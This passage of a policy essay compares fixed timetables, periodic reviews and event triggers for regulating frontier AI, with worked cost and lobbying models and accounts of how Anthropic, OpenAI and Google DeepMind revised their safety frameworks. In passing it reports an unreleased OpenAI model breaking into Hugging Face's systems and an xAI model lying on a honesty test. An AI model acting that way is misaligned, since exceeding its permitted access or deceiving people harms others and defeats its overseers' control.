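Fast progress also makes waiting more dangerous. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He worries that the first policy responses are at least a year behind AI, and points out that Congress can take several years to act. If so, a Congress that legislates only for the dangers it can already see will usually be late. Amodei proposes regulating today's dangers while "laying the foundations" for a faster response to later ones. For that to work,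 officials would need the power to tighten requirements without waiting for another act of Congress.

### Elected bodies and their mistakes

Kydland and Prescott assumed that everyone agrees on the aim of policy when they argued for binding a future government. Voters do not agree about AI, and they may change their minds. If Congress passed a timetable in 2027 with steps up to 2033, Americans would vote in three congressional elections before the last step. By then they might have seen a serious accident, or years of useful products and no accident. Supporters of renegotiation think voters' representatives should be able to act on that experience.

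Political leaders do change position when the evidence changes. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that the most advanced models were progressing much faster than anyone had expected. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

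The democratic argument is weaker against an ordinary law than it first appears, because a later legislature can amend or repeal the law. A timetable changes who has to win a vote. If most legislators come to think a scheduled step is a mistake, a minority may still be able to block its repeal. Under renegotiation, a minority may instead be able to block a stricter rule that most voters want. Anyone who dislikes the first kind of obstruction should also worry about the second.

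Legislators also usually hand the reviews to an agency, because they have neither the time nor the expertise to reset technical standards every year. This may well be sensible, but an agency correcting its own decisions does not give voters the same control as a new vote in the legislature.

### What waiting for information is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the benefit of better evidence against the danger of capture. Suppose a legislature has to choose a strict or a loose safety rule for 2029, and today the risk from AI looks equally likely to turn out high or low. If the risk is high, society loses 40 from the harm a loose rule allows. If the risk is low, society loses 20 from the needless expense and lost products a strict rule causes. Society loses nothing if the rule matches the risk.

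If a legislature fixes the strict rule now and keeps it, the expected loss is half of 20, or 10. The loose rule has an expected loss of 20, so the strict rule is the better guess. If the legislature instead waits for a review when the risk is known, it can choose the right rule in either case and reduce the loss to zero, so the information is worth 10.

Things can go wrong with both arrangements. Suppose the legislature repeals the strict rule with probability r, and the loose rule then applies. The expected cost of the timetable becomes

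10(1 − r) + 20r = 10 + 10r.

Suppose also that companies capture the review with probability c, and that a captured review always chooses the loose rule. The expected cost of the review is then 20c. The review is better when 20c is less than 10 + 10r, or

c < 0.5 + 0.5r.

If repeal is impossible, the review is better as long as the chance of capture is below 50 percent. A 40 percent chance of repeal raises that threshold to 70 percent.

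The two probabilities are likely to rise together, since the same companies would be lobbying many of the same politicians. If they are equal, the review is better whenever c is below 1, because c is then less than 0.5 + 0.5c. Supporters of a timetable therefore have to show that companies find it considerably harder to win a repeal than to weaken a review. For example, if companies have an 80 percent chance of capturing the review, the timetable is better only if the chance of repeal is below 60 percent.

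The example favours the review in several ways, one of which is assuming that honest officials always discover the true risk. If their evidence is right only four times in five, and they follow it, an uncaptured review has an expected cost of 6 instead of zero. The table shows how likely capture can become before the timetable is the better choice.

| Chance that the legislature repeals the strict rule | Limit on capture if the evidence is always right | Limit on capture if the evidence is right four times in five |
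|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 29% |
| 20% | 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 75% | 64% |

If the evidence would be right less than two-thirds of the time, honest officials should choose the strict rule whatever the evidence shows, so waiting for it has no value. The case for renegotiation therefore depends both on today's forecasts being poor and on tests of AI risk becoming reliable by the time of the review. AISI's tests have become much more demanding since April, but if a model solves the hardest available test in every run, that test can't measure how much more the model can do.

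The example also assumes that legislators are equally likely to repeal the strict rule whether the risk is high or low. They might be more willing to drop a rule that has turned out to be unnecessary. Suppose the probability of repeal is 60 percent if the risk is low and 10 percent if it is high. The timetable's expected cost then falls to 6, and the review is better only if the chance of capture is below 30 percent. If legislators repealed the rule at the same average rate regardless of the risk, the review would be better whenever the chance of capture was below 67.5 percent. A timetable that legislators abandon only when the strict rule proves unnecessary therefore already has much of the benefit of a review.

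The size of the possible harm matters even more. If the harm from a loose rule under high risk is 400 instead of 40, the review is preferable when c < 0.05 + 0.95r. The harm from an over-strict rule is then small compared with the harm from a loose one, so the choice depends almost entirely on whether companies are more likely to capture a review or to win a repeal. People who expect AI to pose catastrophic risks should therefore put less weight on correcting an over-strict rule than people who expect ordinary accidents.

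The example also leaves out what happens before 2029. If the legislature could impose the strict rule at once, waiting for a review would leave people exposed in the meantime. The example doesn't include the incentive to prepare for a deadline either. A review weakens that incentive if companies would rather spend money on influencing the outcome than on preparing.

### A review that may not lower the safety margin

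In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for periodic review that tries to limit the damage a weak review could do. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle, though the plan doesn't specify the cycle's length. The plan covers developers that have used, or begun to use, at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would also review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle.

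Each developer would have to address five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems and the automation of AI research. The statute would list these five, so the regulator could add others but could not remove any of them. For each risk, the developer would state how it tests for it, what results would oblige it to act and when it would notify the government. Federal examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms might later take over some of the compliance checks, but they would never judge whether the framework is good enough. The findings would inform the next cycle's standards.

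ARI's main protection against a weak review is a ratchet. The regulator may relax a technical requirement if safety science improves, but the public's safety margin must never fall below its level in the previous cycle. A captured review could still fail to tighten requirements, but it could not openly give up protection that earlier reviews had secured. In the worked example, the ratchet helps only once the rule is strict. If the first standards are loose, a captured review can leave them alone, with a result as bad as before.

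Much would also depend on who measures the safety margin. Suppose a regulator requires outside testing of only a sample of models instead of every model, and a developer shows that its models have become easier to monitor. The developer will argue that easier monitoring makes up for the reduced testing, leaving the margin unchanged. It may be right, but the plan provides no unit for measuring the margin, and the same regulator that companies are trying to influence would have to judge.

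The plan also lets the government require a stronger safeguard of all developers in a later cycle once one company has demonstrated it. A company that can afford the safeguard more easily than its rivals would have a reason to reveal it. A company that would find it expensive might not disclose it, although federal examiners could discover it anyway.

ARI recognises that its cycles work only if they can keep pace with AI. Developers would therefore have to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, because ARI considers such automation the development most likely to move too fast for a fixed cycle. They would also have to report any major change within four business days.

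If a sudden danger arose, a few senior officials named in the statute could order a developer to stop training or using a model, or to recall one already in service. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold it only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This would let the government act between reviews without giving it an open-ended power to shut a company down.

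Under another provision, if the developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI's default is to halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. A company that prolonged the argument would delay its own product, whereas under most of the laws described so far it would put off the cost of complying. It would therefore have good reason to settle quickly, perhaps even when the government was wrong.

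The whole system would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. ARI would stagger reviews of the system's functions through the later years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would examine each function before the system expired. This returns the decision to elected representatives, in line with the democratic argument. But, as with the three-year expiry in the House draft, if Congress did not act, the federal duties would end, and the protected safety margin with them. State laws would still apply, because ARI would leave states free to set stricter requirements throughout.

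### Anthropic's proposal and its interests

Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for federal law alongside Amodei's essay. The law would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of ARI's threshold, and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually, with advice from industry, academics, public bodies and civil society. The agency might also update the guidance on how to comply, subject to safeguards against excessive discretion.

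Within six months of the law's enactment, developers would have to begin engaging an independent evaluator to assess their models. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, and Anthropic says the law may need to require more frequent reports if progress accelerates.

The proposal is least definite about enforcement, which probably matters most to developers. Anthropic wants governments to have some way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk, and sets out a range of options. An agency might fine a developer, prohibit it from releasing further models until it corrects a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. One possible safeguard would allow the agency to act only through the courts. Another would allow it to act only on specified violations, such as a missing report or an independent evaluator's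 finding of significant danger, and not on its own assessment of the risk.

Anthropic suggests that legislators could begin with a "lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice as models become more capable and the evaluation industry matures. It sets no date for this and doesn't say what should happen if nobody revisits the choice, in which case the light enforcement would continue by default. It also doesn't propose anything like ARI's protected safety margin, so a review could narrow the law's coverage as easily as extend it.

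Anthropic is an incumbent and would have to comply with the law. It would save money if strong enforcement came late, and it would be among the best-informed participants at every review. But it is asking for binding duties that go well beyond SB 53, and Amodei supports a government power to block unsafe models. Its interests are a reason to check which of its claims have independent support. AISI's results and the analysis by Schuett and colleagues support the claim that detailed requirements age quickly. Neither shows that enforcement should start light. A law could give an agency strong powers from the start while leaving the technical standards open to revision.

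The company's position has also kept developing. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, Amodei has since published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which sets out a five-part plan for AI legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

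## The case for tying requirements to events

A legislature can decide what developers must do once AI models become dangerous without forecasting when that will happen. It can write the requirement now and have it take effect after a specified event, such as a test result. Developers then don't have to comply before there is a reason to, and they get no scheduled review at which to ask for a weaker requirement. But somebody has to establish that the event has happened, and developers have as much reason to influence that decision as to influence the choice of a date.

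### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the best-known version of this idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, it will delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

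He starts by defining the capability. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model is too dangerous to leave unprotected if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

Testing directly whether a model helps people make biological weapons would mean asking them to build and release one, with and without the model's help. Nobody can do that, so developers use easier substitutes, from laboratory work on harmless microbes to written questions about biology. A model that does badly on the questions is probably far from being a useful adviser, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by acting when tests show that the capability is near.

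The commitment defines the safeguards by their results. Even determined users must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, which a developer can check by having a team of testers try to get it. Terrorists must also be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights. A developer that can't achieve both should not release the model or even store it, and in practice would probably have to pause development when it saw warning signs.

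People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree to such a rule. Those who expect the capability next year expect the safeguards then too, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than the tests. This is a considerable advantage over a timetable, given how badly people forecast AI progress in 2025 and 2026. For example, a requirement tied to AISI's Zero Energy test would have taken effect when two models solved the test, even though AISI's forecast was wrong.

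Karnofsky did not expect the method to suit every risk. It works poorly for harm that builds up through many small incidents, and the capabilities that worry people today may turn out to be the wrong ones to focus on. He also did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought governments might be able to turn the commitments into regulation after about two years of practice, or around now.

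### The government's choice when a trigger fires

A trigger might also ease the commitment problem. In the preparation game described earlier, where disruption is 30, the government postpones the rule if the safety benefit is 20 but enforces it if the benefit is 35. A fixed date can arrive in either situation, but a well-chosen trigger fires only when the danger is high, which makes the benefit of enforcement high too.

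However, a more dangerous model is usually also more useful, so stopping it causes more disruption. If the disruption rises from 30 to 50 while the benefit of stopping the model rises to 35, the government again prefers to postpone. It would follow the rule only if postponing carried a political penalty above 15.

Companies also have to prepare for a requirement without knowing when it will take effect. Karnofsky thinks they can do this by forecasting their own models' capabilities and hiring accordingly. He quotes a statement by Anthropic that its security and testing teams had to hire much faster for this reason. But if a company expects a capability to arrive a year later than it does, it will have a valuable model with no safeguards and a strong incentive to argue that the requirement has not been triggered.

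### Waiting until compliance is cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O’Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes tying some safety rules to a very different event, so that they take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. O’Keefe and Frazier say they generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, and the proposal is meant to appeal to both sides. Companies would not have to follow a rule while compliance was expensive, and legislators could pass it before they knew when compliance would become cheap.

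O'Keefe and Frazier's sample law would fine anyone who exports the weights of certain models without authorisation. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make a person without advanced training 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Human experts currently do much of the testing for these capabilities, which large developers can afford more easily than small ones. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could do the testing. The tool could wrongly include no more than 1 percent of models and wrongly miss no more than 1 percent. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every regulated company on fair terms, and produce a summary that people could check. All these numbers are only illustrations.

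The tool's error rates would be harder to observe than its price. To be 95 percent confident that a tool misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, a regulator would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a single miss, and nobody has that many. Testers could make modified versions of existing models, but these would resemble each other, and someone would still have to establish by slower methods that each one was dangerous. The tool could also be a hazard. O'Keefe and Frazier note that someone could use its verdicts to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

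The rule's proponents acknowledge that measuring the savings would be difficult, and that the rule could come too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools for compliance do. Some duties also can't become much cheaper. For example, AI agents cannot guard a data centre, and software cannot shorten a compulsory six-month wait.

Companies would have less reason to fight the rule if compliance were cheap, which is the proposal's main attraction here. But the large developers are probably best placed to build the tool, and they remain unregulated until somebody builds it. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the law to create a market that draws in other firms, and suggest subsidies and advance purchase commitments to help. Without that help, a firm would be investing in a product that no customer has to buy until an official approves it.

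### Who decides that the event has occurred

Computing thresholds leave the least room for argument, because a company can count the operations in a training run. But cheaper hardware and better methods make any fixed threshold outdated. O'Keefe and Frazier report that a run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million when policymakers proposed that threshold in 2023. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs $25 million by 2027. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would therefore have covered only models that passed a $100 million cost threshold as well as a computing threshold. A cost threshold protects small companies, but it also exempts a dangerous model once it becomes cheap to train. Since training computation has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do, some authors would now look at a company's total AI spending. That measure reliably identifies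 the richest developers but gives very little information about any particular model.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they give companies more to dispute, even when the limit is a precise number. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply to models designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent.

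Developers also control most of the evidence. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or only one attempt, and an outsider who sees the score can't easily tell why it failed. Testers can do this without intending to deceive anyone. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

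The law could give the decision to an official, as O'Keefe and Frazier's clause does. But their clause sets no deadline for the Secretary of Commerce to consider the question, so the law would never take effect if the secretary never did so. Companies' proposals tend to be vague on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's plan for federal law and found that it was much more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, thresholds or which bodies would do the assessments.

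A rule's default when the evidence is unclear may matter more than who weighs the evidence. If a requirement applies only once someone has proved that a model is dangerous, every doubt favours the developer. A law could instead apply the requirement unless the developer shows that its model is still well below the threshold. Anthropic adopted the second kind of rule for itself in 2024, and the results are among the best evidence on how triggers work.

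### What Anthropic did with its triggers

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into levels. One level, ASL-3, was meant to stop people with modest resources from stealing a model or using it to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

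That trigger led Anthropic to put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, although it wasn't certain that any model had passed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and that the cost to the company was reasonable.

Anthropic also changed the policy repeatedly. The changes in the table come from the log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dates and explains each revision.

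| Date | Change | How close the trigger was | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes. Dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of safeguards one level ahead. | ASL-3 took effect two months later. | Capabilities do not come in neat levels, so it would review all thresholds at each upgrade. |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop. Previously it excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. | ASL-3 took effect the same month. | The main danger was many users getting round the filters, not a few employees stealing the model. |
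| February 2026 | Dropped the unconditional promise to pause. | Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that models had reached some thresholds. | Ambiguous tests, slow governments, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. |
| July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. | Anthropic did not say. | The threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which had proved hard to define. |

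The February revision was by far the most important. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not in itself have created much extra work, because it required a written case that the main risks from misaligned models were under control, and Anthropic was already publishing a similar report voluntarily. The more demanding commitments applied to later levels. Anthropic quotes a RAND study describing security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", and explains that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching those levels.

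Biology is an example of the ambiguity Anthropic describes. Its models had come to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and those results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

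Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, supported dropping the promise. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but his account is an unusually direct description of the weakness in triggers, from someone who had done as much as anyone to promote them. Another executive cited competition, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if rivals were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

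Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures and Anthropic has to match them. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one of those competitors cannot show such measures, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

The July revision affects when these promises apply, because "highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Models cross it if they can replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved that pace, but AI systems doing research kept it at its normal level. Under the July wording, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace hasn't risen. It argues that such a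 trend would probably continue steadily instead of accelerating. That may be right, but under this wording AI could be doing a very large share of the research before the promises take effect.

Reactions to the February change were divided. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that developers will now find it harder to reach agreements with each other or with governments. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

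### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower. OpenAI dropped that limit in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

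The first part of this is a smaller change than it sounds. The old framework scored a model after its safeguards were in place, so a model with dangerous capabilities could already be released if the safeguards brought the risk down to medium. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now says that a model with High capabilities must wait until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The allowance for rivals' releases, however, does loosen the requirements. OpenAI presented the update as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising them. It also thought the triggers were close, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) quotes the framework's statement that systems would "soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

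The first dispute over cybersecurity came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in that area. Critics said the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, which the company had no robust way to measure. Gallagher cites two outside analysts who found no ambiguity. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written much earlier, said only that a High cyber rating would "probably" require such safeguards, so OpenAI's defence is not obviously an afterthought. Either way, once the model was rated High, OpenAI decided what its own rule required.

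OpenAI approached its highest threshold in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The April 2025 framework had required safeguards during development at that level but had not yet specified them. OpenAI began to rewrite the framework, tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company thus accepted serious disruption to its work as it approached a trigger. But another of its unreleased models had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI named both events as reasons, so it is impossible to say whether the threshold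 alone would have been enough.

The recorded dispute at Google DeepMind is about how the company applied its framework. The 2024 version let the company decide, case by case, which safeguards a dangerous capability required, so it contained fewer commitments that Google could break. The version in force in early 2026 committed Google to new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When asked about new evaluations, Google told Gallagher's organisation that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had run further tests, which confirmed the system was safe. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, which suggests to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running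 on a new model all along.

### New knowledge or relief from a promise

A company should change its rules when it learns something, so the number of revisions proves little. A more useful test is whether the reason for a change depends on something the company didn't know when it made the promise.

Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous tests passes this check because it came from more than two years of trying to apply them. The argument about competitors fails it, because Karnofsky's primer had already discussed the possibility in 2024 and suggested that companies include an escape clause for it. OpenAI added such a clause, its allowance for rivals' releases, when it believed its thresholds were near. Anthropic's exclusion of insiders in May 2025 rests on an argument about who the likely attackers are. That argument may well be correct, but Anthropic cited no new finding about insiders and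 made the change in the month the standard became binding.

Anthropic's new threshold for state weapons programmes tightened requirements for a more distant capability, while the insider exclusion and the end of the promise to pause relaxed duties that were already due or getting closer. With so few cases, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it fits what happened in May 2025, when Anthropic kept to a trigger because the safeguards were affordable.

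### How far this applies to law

All these promises were voluntary, so they are only partial evidence of how legal triggers would work. Anthropic can change its policy with the approval of its own board, but to change a law a company would have to persuade a legislature. A law would also bind the company's domestic rivals, which would remove much of the competitive reason for backing out, although foreign developers might not be covered.

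A regulator would face the same unclear test results as the developer but know less about the model, and it would get most of its information from the company whose product was at stake. If no developers can protect their weights from the most capable states, a law requiring them to would force the regulator to either stop every developer or relax the rule, and it would come under enormous pressure to relax it.

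Existing laws have done little to make the voluntary triggers binding. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic wrote a separate document for that purpose. Gallagher says this document sets out levels of risk without binding safeguards for each. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most important measures and address other legal requirements elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework for its legal duties, and says its internal practices go further than the law requires.

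Anthropic has returned to setting dates for some of its own goals. For instance, it planned to build an internal system by 1 January 2027 that could match all the outside participants in its reward programme at finding ways round its weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished the system in October 2026. These goals are not binding, and the company chooses ones it considers achievable.

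Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. No published threshold required the pause, and none determines when it ends.

The same day, Amodei proposed a legal trigger that would need much less measurement. After training a model that advances the frontier, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is far too short to matter. The length is negotiable, but a regulator could check when training ended far more easily than whether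 a model would help an amateur build a weapon. The company might still dispute whether its model had advanced the frontier.

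## Do incumbents gain more from one negotiation or from many?

Periodic renegotiation involves more negotiations than a timetable, but that alone doesn't give incumbents more influence, because safety advocates can take part in every review too. A company that has to win four reviews could lose any of them.

### A contest over one requirement

Economists often study lobbying with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. In it, two sides compete for something only one can have, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

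Suppose a legislature has to choose between a strict and a loose safety requirement. The loose one is worth $90 million to the companies, and the strict one is worth $10 million to safety advocates. If the companies spend x and the advocates spend y, both in millions, the advocates win with probability y/(x + y). Each side keeps spending until a further dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. For the companies and the advocates respectively, this means

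90y/(x + y)² = 1 and 10x/(x + y)² = 1.

Together these give x = 9y. The companies spend $8.1 million and the advocates $0.9 million, so the advocates win 10 percent of the time, which is also their share of the total stakes. On average they win $1 million and spend $900,000, a net gain of $100,000.

The $10 million is only what organised advocates would pay to get the strict requirement. The requirement could be worth far more to the public, but people who each gain a little from a rule rarely hire a lobbyist.

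The 90-10 split is invented but not outlandish. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Industry also accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year. These figures are rough guides at best, because companies in the industry want different things.

### The cost of taking part

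The legislature could instead divide the requirement into four equal steps and decide each at a separate review. Incumbents would then have $22.5 million at stake in each review and the advocates $2.5 million, so the advocates' chance of winning would still be 10 percent. But the cost of taking part doesn't shrink with the stakes, because somebody has to read the agency's documents, find experts and attend the hearing each time. The table uses an assumed cost to the advocates of $50,000 per review.

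| | One negotiation | Each of four reviews | All four reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' spending on the contest | $900,000 | $225,000 | $900,000 |
| Net gain before the cost of taking part | $100,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Net gain after the cost of taking part | $50,000 | −$25,000 | −$100,000 |

The advocates attend the single negotiation and skip all four reviews. The companies then win every step almost unopposed, and at hardly any expense.

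*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar result by Hillman and Riley (1989), in which contenders who value the prize less may stay out of the contest. This could explain why so few groups lobby.

The result depends on the reviews being equally important. If one review decides more than half of what is at stake, the advocates gain more than $50,000 from it and will attend. The result also depends on the advocates paying the full cost every time. If the first review costs them $50,000 but later ones cost only $10,000 each, because they have already hired staff and learned the subject, the total is $80,000 and they do better to attend all four. Money for a permanent team of experts could therefore matter more than the number of reviews. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise outside industry, though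 for broader reasons.

### Winning the same step twice

A timetable can also help advocates by fixing a step long before it takes effect. At the 15 percent discount rate used earlier, $90 million about six and a half years away is worth $36 million to companies today. If the advocates still value the step at $10 million, their chance of winning rises to 10/46, or about 22 percent.

This requires the advocates to be more patient than the companies. If both discount the future at the same rate, the advocates' $10 million shrinks to $4 million and their chance goes back to 10 percent. An organisation whose purpose is to prevent catastrophes may care about 2033 as much as about next year, but its donors may not.

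The advocates face a larger difficulty when the step falls due. If companies can reopen it on equal terms, they will fight for the full $90 million, and the advocates will win that second contest only 10 percent of the time. The advocates need to win both contests, and their chance of doing so is about 2 percent. A timetable this easy to reopen leaves them worse off than if they had no timetable and negotiated once, on the due date.

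Legislators can make a scheduled step harder to overturn than to defend. One way to model this is to multiply the advocates' effort in the second contest by a constant k, which changes their chance of winning it to

10k/(10k + 90).

To get back to 10 percent overall, they have to win the second contest 46 percent of the time. This requires k to be about 7.7, which means that overturning the step must be nearly eight times as hard for the companies as defending it is for the advocates.

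Even that figure may be too low, because the calculation assumes that both sides fight at enactment as if the date were going to hold. If they foresee a second contest on equal terms, victory at enactment is worth only $100,000 to the advocates, which is all they can expect to gain from defending it later, so they would hardly fight for it. For the advocates to have a 10 percent chance overall when both sides plan ahead, overturning the step has to be about 24 times as hard. If the other assumptions are roughly right, the figure for a real law is probably between 8 and 24, because lobbyists know that legislators can amend a law, but lobbyists seldom plan six years ahead.

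The stakes can also change in the meantime. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have grown so fast that a step worth $90 million to the industry today might be worth $270 million when it falls due. The advocates' chance of winning an equal contest would then be under 4 percent. A serious accident could instead raise their chance by bringing them more supporters and money.

### How much depends on the model

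The finding that advocates skip the reviews is fragile because it depends on the assumption that the hundredth meeting with a legislator does as much good as the first. If returns to lobbying diminish, so that success depends on the square root of each side's effort, the advocates win 25 percent of the time. Their net gain rises to about $1.6 million from a single negotiation and about $390,000 from each of four reviews, so a $50,000 cost would not keep them away. The need to win twice is less sensitive to this assumption, since winning twice is harder than winning once in any version of the model.

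Tullock's formula also makes success depend on the ratio between the two sides' efforts. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that several results differ significantly if success depends on the difference instead. A side that spends nothing can then sometimes win, for example because an official reads the evidence without prompting.

Each side in the model acts as a single organisation, but real developers may each leave the lobbying to the others, or disagree about what they want. People who would benefit from safer AI have more trouble organising, because there are many more of them and each has less to gain.

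Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues also consider what happens if the two sides can strike a deal after the contest. Suppose the advocates win a strict requirement that they value at $10 million and that the companies would pay up to $90 million to escape. If the companies can instead offer other safety measures worth $50 million to the advocates, at a cost of $50 million to themselves, both sides gain. Each side then has $50 million at stake in the original contest, so the advocates win half the time, although the original requirement never takes effect. Political bargains are much less exact, but when a legislature postpones a date, it helps to know what, if anything, the companies gave up in return.

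### Anti-dumping duties every five years

Trade law offers hundreds of cases in which the same question is reviewed repeatedly. An anti-dumping duty is an extra tariff on goods that foreign companies sell at an unfairly low price, and a countervailing duty offsets a foreign subsidy. Domestic producers gain a lot from these duties, while importers and their customers bear the cost.

In the United States, the Commerce Department must revoke each duty after five years unless it finds that dumping or subsidies would probably continue or return, and the US International Trade Commission finds the same about injury to the domestic industry (USITC (2026)). If enough interested parties respond, the Commission usually holds a full review with a hearing and questionnaires. Otherwise it normally conducts an expedited review, using the facts it already has.

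The figures in the table come from USITC's *Five-Year (“Sunset”) Review Status* (2008) and cover reviews that began between July 1998 and September 2008. They leave out cases that were still pending.

| What happened | Duties | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No domestic producer responded | 126 | 0 | 0% |
| Expedited review | 118 | 113 | 96% |
| Full review | 425 | 272 | 64% |

Producers therefore won most of the reviews they took part in, even though the default was against them. They did especially well in expedited reviews, which usually happen when the other side doesn't respond adequately. The third review of the duty on Chinese diamond sawblades, in 2026, is typical. The Commission found the domestic response adequate and the opposing side's inadequate, held an expedited review, and kept the duty in October.

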